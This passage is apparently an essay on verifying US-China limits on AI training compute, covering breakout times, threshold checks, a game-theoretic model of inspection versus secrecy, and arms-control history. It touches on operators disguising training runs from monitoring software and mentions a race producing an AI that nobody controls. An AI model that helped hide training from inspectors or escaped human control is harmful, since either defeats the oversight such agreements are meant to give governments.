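Inspectors might have very little time to detect a banned training run before it finishes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one of the largest AI data centers could in theory sustain about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s during training. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about nine hours, and one of 10^26 about four days. If inspectors examined a site's records once a quarter, they might not discover the run until almost three months after the model was finished. Daley writes that a system provides information, "not a warning", if it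 detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

A full inventory would let a rival estimate the shortest possible breakout time in advance. A sealed total could provide some of the same assurance without revealing the actual stock. If a state proved that it had fewer than 1 million H100-equivalents, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take it at least 12 days with every chip at top speed, or six if the chips used 8-bit arithmetic.

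The largest powers already have too many chips for such a proof to be reassuring. The five largest American owners alone have roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. If all those chips could work on one run at 40 percent of top speed, they would complete 10^27 FLOP in about two days. But the owners could not easily combine their chips, and a larger model would need data, tested software and preparatory experiments. A developer that had obeyed the limit for years would also have no recent experience with larger runs. Much of the preparation could be legal, however, so inspectors should not count on it for warning.

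States could gain time by making the chips slow to convert. If an operator had divided a site into pods, it would have to rewire the building before a large training run, and inspectors or cameras could see the work. Sensors might also detect when chips normally used to serve customers are switched to training. According to MIRI, Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari have developed software that recognizes training from measurements such as memory use and power consumption. They also describe a way for it to detect disguised training, but governments would still need to test it against operators trying to evade it.

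Daley recommends monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that can begin with extra inspections or the loss of market access. These measures require frequent data, from which inspectors would learn how quickly a site could switch from commercial work to a large training run. The state could mobilize the site for military purposes just as quickly, so a state that gives its rival a reliable estimate of its own breakout time also reveals its speed of mobilization.

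### Whether a total is worth checking

In his 2026 overview of verification, Cankaya expects that checking only a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to guard against covert AI development or deployment. An operator could report an accurate total without revealing anything about what the model had learned or what people were using it for.

His argument concerns a more ambitious agreement than a compute limit alone. In his example, states would require models to reason in a form that humans can read, report every system during and after training, deploy only approved systems, and ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. Inspectors could not verify compliance with those rules from any FLOP total. If the only rule were that no run may exceed 10^25 FLOP, they could verify compliance from a reliable total for each run.

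A state could obey that rule and still develop the capability its rivals feared. Cankaya instead proposes collecting evidence that can identify every separate piece of work a model does. He wants inspectors to be able to ask new questions as the rules change and re-examine old records with better software. This would help them respond to distillation or new ways of using models. But the state would lose the main protection of a threshold check, which is knowing in advance every question it will have to answer. Cankaya asks whether his proposal tries to do too much.

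Daley defends limits on training runs for a more modest purpose, which is to give each side warning of what the other is doing. In his main example, states may still train large models, but they must declare any run above a threshold in advance and allow monitoring. He calls the threshold a "feasible warning indicator" and accepts that it doesn't measure capability. A large run still needs many chips, a lot of power and careful coordination, so it can leave evidence before the model is finished. He does not expect the threshold to remain a good indicator permanently.

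An imperfect indicator does much less harm in a warning system than in a ban. If the threshold is too high, the rival isn't notified of some important runs, but it may still learn about them from other sources. The parties could also lower the threshold every year without shutting down projects already under way. But declaring runs discloses more than a simple ban does.

Checks also don't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. Cankaya applies a rule from cryptography, by which cheating stops being worthwhile when

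chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a state would lose four times what it hoped to gain by being caught cheating, a detection chance above 25 percent should be enough to deter it. This low threshold favors simple checks on totals, especially combined with whistleblowers and satellites. But the threat of detection only works against a state that is breaking a rule and wants to hide it. That includes a secret training run spread over a hundred small sites, but not better algorithms, longer computation per answer or a growing stock of chips, which a limit on training runs alone doesn't prohibit.

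Cankaya's objection is therefore strongest against a permanent ban at a fixed FLOP threshold. If training methods became six times more efficient each year, a ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP would permit, after two years, models that would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train when the parties signed. A run limit looks much more defensible as a warning system that the parties review every year, at least while the most capable models still require large training runs.

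## Whether disclosing less makes an agreement possible

Even a limit that serves only as a warning requires each state to let the other monitor it, and whether rivals accept this depends on what else the monitoring reveals. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why states so rarely limit their weapons, even though both sides in an arms race would save money by stopping. They argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Such inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which many scholars blame for the lack of agreements.

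### Two states and a secret project

In the model, state A monitors and state B might arm. In every period they divide something both want, such as influence over a region. A either proposes a division or starts a conflict, which ends the game. If A makes a proposal, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. Rejecting the proposal also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can then pay for a secret weapons project.

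"Conflict" can mean war, sabotage, sanctions or an arms race, since all are costly ways for A to protect its position. In the case of AI, the secret project could be a banned training run, and A might respond by attacking data centers or starting a larger run of its own.

τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If B stays closed, A has only its satellites, spies and other intelligence, so τ may be low. Opening raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

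The table lists the model's quantities, with values invented for this example. The whole prize for one period is worth 1. Each state values each period's prize at 90 percent of the previous period's, so the prize over all periods is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work succeeds | 0.2 |
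| k | Cost of one period of secret work | 0.1 |
| W_c^A, W_c^B | What A and B expect from conflict if B is closed | 5 and 4 |
| W_o^A, W_o^B | The same if B is open to monitoring | 5 + cτ and 4 − cτ |
| W_n^A, W_n^B | The same once B's project has succeeded | 1 and 8 |
| V_c^A, V_c^B | What A and B get if they make no deal | 5 and 4 |
| V_p^A, V_p^B | What A and B get after A catches B cheating | 5 + cτ and 4 − cτ |
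| S | What a deal saves, or 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B | 1 |

The constant c measures how much military advantage A gains along with a given chance of detection. If c is 1 and τ is 0.5, opening up shifts half the value of a conflict from B to A. The straight-line relationship is a simplification, since Coe and Vaynman require only that more openness never hurts A or helps B in a conflict.

The values for "no deal" follow from a rule in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix. If A tolerated B's project, B could expect at least 4.79, even if A conceded nothing in the meantime. The project's expected cost would reduce the total from 10 to 9.64, leaving A at most 4.86. A can expect 5 from a conflict, so it starts one, and B gets 4.

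### The floor and the ceiling on openness

A deal in which B admits monitors has to meet two conditions. B must not profit from cheating secretly while the monitors are there:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

The right side is B's expected gain from one period of secret work, minus its cost. The left side is what B risks. A can offer B a reward of at most S, the value that the deal saves, for complying. B loses this reward if the project succeeds and becomes known, which has probability λ, or if it fails and A detects the attempt, which has probability τ(1 − λ). The condition therefore sets a minimum for τ.

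If B stays closed, the same rule applies, but with the values for a closed state and the lower τ that A can achieve on its own. Satellites could monitor the SALT I missile freeze well enough to satisfy the rule, so that agreement needed no inspectors. In the example, A can detect nothing on its own. The left side of the rule is then 0.18 and the right side is 0.62, so a deal without monitoring is impossible.

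The other condition concerns open betrayal. A could attack while it still has the advantage that monitoring gave it, and B could expel the monitors and then arm. A deal is possible only if

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side is the sum of what each state would get from its best betrayal, including the 1 that they share in the current period. If the sum exceeds the total value available, no division can give both states a reason to keep the deal. Greater openness raises W_o^A, so this condition sets a ceiling on τ. The states can reach an agreement only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

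If monitoring gave A no military advantage, there would be no ceiling. Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal would then always be possible, however much B stood to gain from cheating and even if monitoring might miss it. In their theory, secrecy about arming can prevent a deal only because A can't credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors see.

### What the example implies for a threshold check

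With the example's values, the conditions reduce to two short inequalities:

floor: 0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.62 + 0.18cτ

ceiling: 9.72 + 0.9cτ ≤ 10

Suppose c is 1 for a full inventory and 0.3 for a threshold check. The table adds two other values for comparison.

| Military advantage revealed (c) | Lowest τ that deters cheating | Highest τ that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full inventory) | 0.81 | 0.31 | No |
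| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Barely |
| 0.3 (threshold check) | 0.66 | No effective ceiling | Yes, if τ is at least 0.66 |
| 0 (no advantage) | 0.61 | No effective ceiling | Yes, if τ is at least 0.61 |

With a full inventory, A would need an 81 percent chance of detection, but B could not safely allow more than 31 percent. At 81 percent, the two betrayals would be worth 10.45 in total, more than the 10 available. The threshold check removes this obstacle and also lowers the chance of detection A needs to 66 percent. A would have a smaller advantage in a conflict, so it could leave B a larger share under the deal, which would make a secret project less tempting to B.

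The result depends on keeping τ high, and a threshold check can make that harder because it leaves undeclared sites unaccounted for. A cheater will work wherever detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 50 percent at undeclared ones, the τ that matters is 0.5. The deal then fails, and better protection of secrets could not prevent this, because the floor would still be 0.61 even if c were zero.

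Slowing the secret project could make an agreement possible. If one period of work had a 10 percent chance of success instead of 20, a detection chance of 0.5 would be just enough, even with c at 1. A would also tolerate B's arming without a deal, so they would have less to fight about. Measures that make chips slow to convert, such as dividing a site into pods, might therefore help as much as hiding the total.

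All these numbers are invented, and there appears to be no published estimate of c for AI. The closest work, which Daley mentions, measures leaks in six limited verification tasks, but someone would still have to estimate how much military advantage the leaked information gives. The model can show that disclosing less might make a deal possible, but not that threshold checks disclose little enough for the United States and China.

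Some of the model's assumptions also favor agreement. Both states learn immediately when B's project succeeds, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A state with a secret AI system might prefer to use it quietly and keep collecting the rewards of compliance. The model has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would not change the results qualitatively, but more false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, since an honest state might still be punished. That matters if satellites flag thousands of ordinary buildings.

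In a version of their model where both states can arm, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is possible only if the tradeoff is mild enough for both. Outsiders already know much more about American chips than about Chinese ones, so China would probably lose more secrecy from a full inventory. A threshold check that disclosed little enough to satisfy Washington might therefore disclose too much for Beijing.

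### Iraq and the years between the wars

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end those programs. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had proved it had disarmed.

Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein feared for his safety. The United States was secretly helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit would reveal how his guards protected him. The office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

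Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The same mistake could easily happen under an AI agreement. A state that kept inspectors out of a data center might be hiding a banned run, or it might be protecting its intelligence agency's software in the same building.

The talks between the world wars show how the tradeoff can determine which weapons states limit. Spies could monitor large warships, but limits on armies and air forces required inspections, which Britain refused. If inspectors had revealed how low Britain's weapons stocks were, France would have had reason to doubt the British promise to defend it against Germany. The United States also worried that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

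Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have avoided the problem by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could have verified such a ban, but the cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous. A very low cap on AI sites similarly makes violations easier to recognize by outlawing ordinary commercial work.

Together with the Cold War, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes them important cases, but it doesn't prove that the tradeoff caused most of the failures. A government can also cite espionage to avoid a limit it dislikes for other reasons. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Each government also negotiates based on what it believes c to be, and that belief can be wrong.

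### Four designs compared

The designs differ in how they divide the risk between the two states.

| Design | What the inspected state discloses | What the inspecting state can miss | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inventory | The number, type and location of its chips | Chips that never entered the supply records, and banned work on known chips | That the supply records are accurate and that the rival won't use the list for targeting |
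| Sealed inventory | That the total is under the limit, plus any entries it opens | Sites and chips that nobody entered | The cryptography, the reports from chip factories and the spot checks |
| Threshold checks with challenge inspections | The location of declared sites, whether each is under the limit, and whatever inspectors see at suspected sites | Small sites that nobody suspects, and records that the host erases before a visit | That intelligence produces good leads, that the host admits inspectors, and that the rival won't use visits to spy |
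| Absence checks backed only by intelligence | That the banned object or activity is absent from the places checked | Well-hidden sites, and banned work that looks like permitted work | Each state's own intelligence agencies |

A full inventory offers the best chance of detection and probably the highest c. It lets inspectors check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. The IAEA applies both tests, and Baker and colleagues drew on them for their framework. Relying on intelligence discloses the least, but researchers doubt that satellites could find some well-hidden government sites, even ones with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

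A sealed inventory could in principle combine good detection with a low c, provided that chip factories' deliveries go into the same sealed record. That makes it the most attractive of the four in theory, but it is also the least tested. It would also miss chips that a state acquired before the record began, unless inspectors found another way to count them.

Threshold checks with challenge inspections depend less on new technology and suit a high limit on site size, but they would probably leave τ below the floor under a low limit on training runs.

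A neutral inspectorate could reduce c under any of these designs by telling the rival only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could, in theory, remove the tradeoff entirely. But one side may suspect the inspectorate of bias, and the other may expect it to contain spies, as Iraq did with good reason.

The parties could also exempt the most sensitive sites from monitoring. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this because access to the bases would have given the United States targeting information, and Iran might have rejected a deal that required it. Exempting military data centers would likewise make an AI agreement easier to accept, but a cheater would then know where to put the banned run.

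### Whether AI is too widespread to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of the tradeoff depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely it is used in other military and civilian activities. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access, which exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

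Of the 24 military technologies studied, five spent at least part of their history in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. The only agreement found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

Space technology moved into the zone over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from weapons. By the late 1970s, armed forces and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans said it was not a weapon but struggled to offer a way to verify that. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

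Nuclear technology fell outside the dead zone because it has few uses. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors need close access, but that access reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West Germany worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear companies, but it did not claim that they would expose its wider defenses.

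Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest regulating behavior instead, such as how a state uses AI, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

Their argument applies most directly to bans on military uses of AI. A cap on computing power covers both military and civilian software, so inspectors don't need to tell them apart. Their study also excluded technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so it doesn't test a limit on chips. They say that including these technologies would have appeared to support their theory, since most would fall in the dead zone and no agreement limits them, but that states may have had little reason to limit them. The risk of disclosure still applies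 to a cap, because hospitals, banks and armies use the same chips and a full inventory would expose all of them.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work but are optimistic about controlling projects to build superintelligence. They expect such a project to need the largest data centers, which are easy to distinguish from those used for most civilian AI work. Since superintelligence doesn't exist yet, no economy depends on it. States could protect other secrets by keeping large training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

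They also think an agreement can work even if verification is far from perfect, because a race would endanger even the winner. It could provoke a war, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

In their illustration, both states get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race. Suppose that a state racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, which is the order their argument requires. A state that puts the chance of its rival cooperating at p should then cooperate if

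10p ≥ 2p + 1(1 − p)

This holds whenever p is at least 1/9, or about 11 percent. But if racing alone were worth 11 instead of 2, a state would do better by racing whatever it expected its rival to do. Verification alone could not then create trust, and the agreement would need penalties. This optimistic result therefore depends on governments believing that a state that won the race alone would also be in grave danger.

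Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that distributed training or much better algorithms would make control harder. Developers have made progress on both since 2024, which weakens the claim that a banned project would have to be conspicuous.

### The case against counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They call it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" verification to AI, which they see as an industrial capability and not a class of weapons. The same model can draft a legal document in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could count. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them.)

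That example is a good objection to verifying how people use a model, but a much weaker one to limiting the size of training runs, because that limit applies before anyone has used the model. Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not amenable to inspections or ceilings, but they do not examine the proposals for measuring computing time. They propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips and the tools to make them. That policy also depends on tracking hardware, and they concede that current enforcement has gaps.

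Their political objections are harder to answer. They expect American courts and companies to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party lets its own members ignore it. They also point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. In the model, A always carries out its best punishment once it detects cheating. If B expects A to hesitate, even perfect detection may not deter B from cheating.

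*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies a technical gap.

 

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, but the same paper notes that no comparable method can detect in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Research on what happens inside models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. This is a reason to limit computing power, which inspectors can at least try to measure, but also to doubt that the limit will correspond to how dangerous a system is.

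In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre consider a total ban on military AI unworkable, but think states might restrict some uses and could verify compliance partly by restricting computing hardware. They conclude from earlier treaties that arms control works best when the rule is simple, few countries have to agree, and the weapon is not especially valuable. A single FLOP limit between the United States and China would be simple and involve only two countries, but both governments consider advanced AI extremely valuable.

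Technical studies of verification mostly set this problem aside. Scher and Thiergart, for example, assume that key decision-makers are committed to cooperation and examine what inspectors could then do. They also note that the United States might not need an agreement if export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. Daley similarly argues that a state that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, while the state that is behind may welcome a warning.

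### Who decides that verification is good enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

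Daley uses the dispute to argue that deciding how much verification is enough is a political choice. No seismologist had calculated that three inspections were too few and seven enough. If there had been 100 suspicious tremors a year, three random visits would have given a secret test a 3 percent chance of being inspected, and seven visits a 7 percent chance. Scientists could calculate those percentages, but each government had to decide what risk it would accept.

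He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how politicians can also exploit genuine uncertainty. A test in a very large underground cavity does produce weaker seismic waves. Opponents of a ban could assume that a cheater would find suitable rock, dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the explosion, then argue that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Supporters could stress how difficult these steps would be. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for acceptable risk followed from the evidence.

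Opponents would have many more chances to use this tactic against an AI agreement. The parties would have to decide how large an undeclared run they must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon, and how to count a run spread over many sites. Some objections to these choices would reveal real defects, but others would be attempts to block the agreement by demanding a level of certainty that no system could provide.

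Daley expects these disputes to be self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better AI can make this worse, because software that finds violations can also extract secrets from the compliance data. A threshold check could slow the cycle by reducing the initial fear of spying, but it also leaves more of the uncertainty that opponents exploit.

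He recommends that experts from both countries test verification methods together before their governments take fixed positions. The experts would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to simulate, let others repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty even when the methods had to stay secret. An international group of scientists did similar work for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short cycles of testing that could begin unofficially.

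Such tests could narrow the disagreement about τ and perhaps about c. They could not show how much a successful violation would be worth, and the worked example is very sensitive to that. With c at 0.3, a deal is possible if a successful secret project raises B's value in a conflict to 8. If the value is 8.5, A needs a detection chance of at least 0.80, but B can safely allow no more than 0.70. Two officials who accept the same test results and threshold check could still disagree about whether to sign because one thinks a banned AI model would be slightly more powerful.
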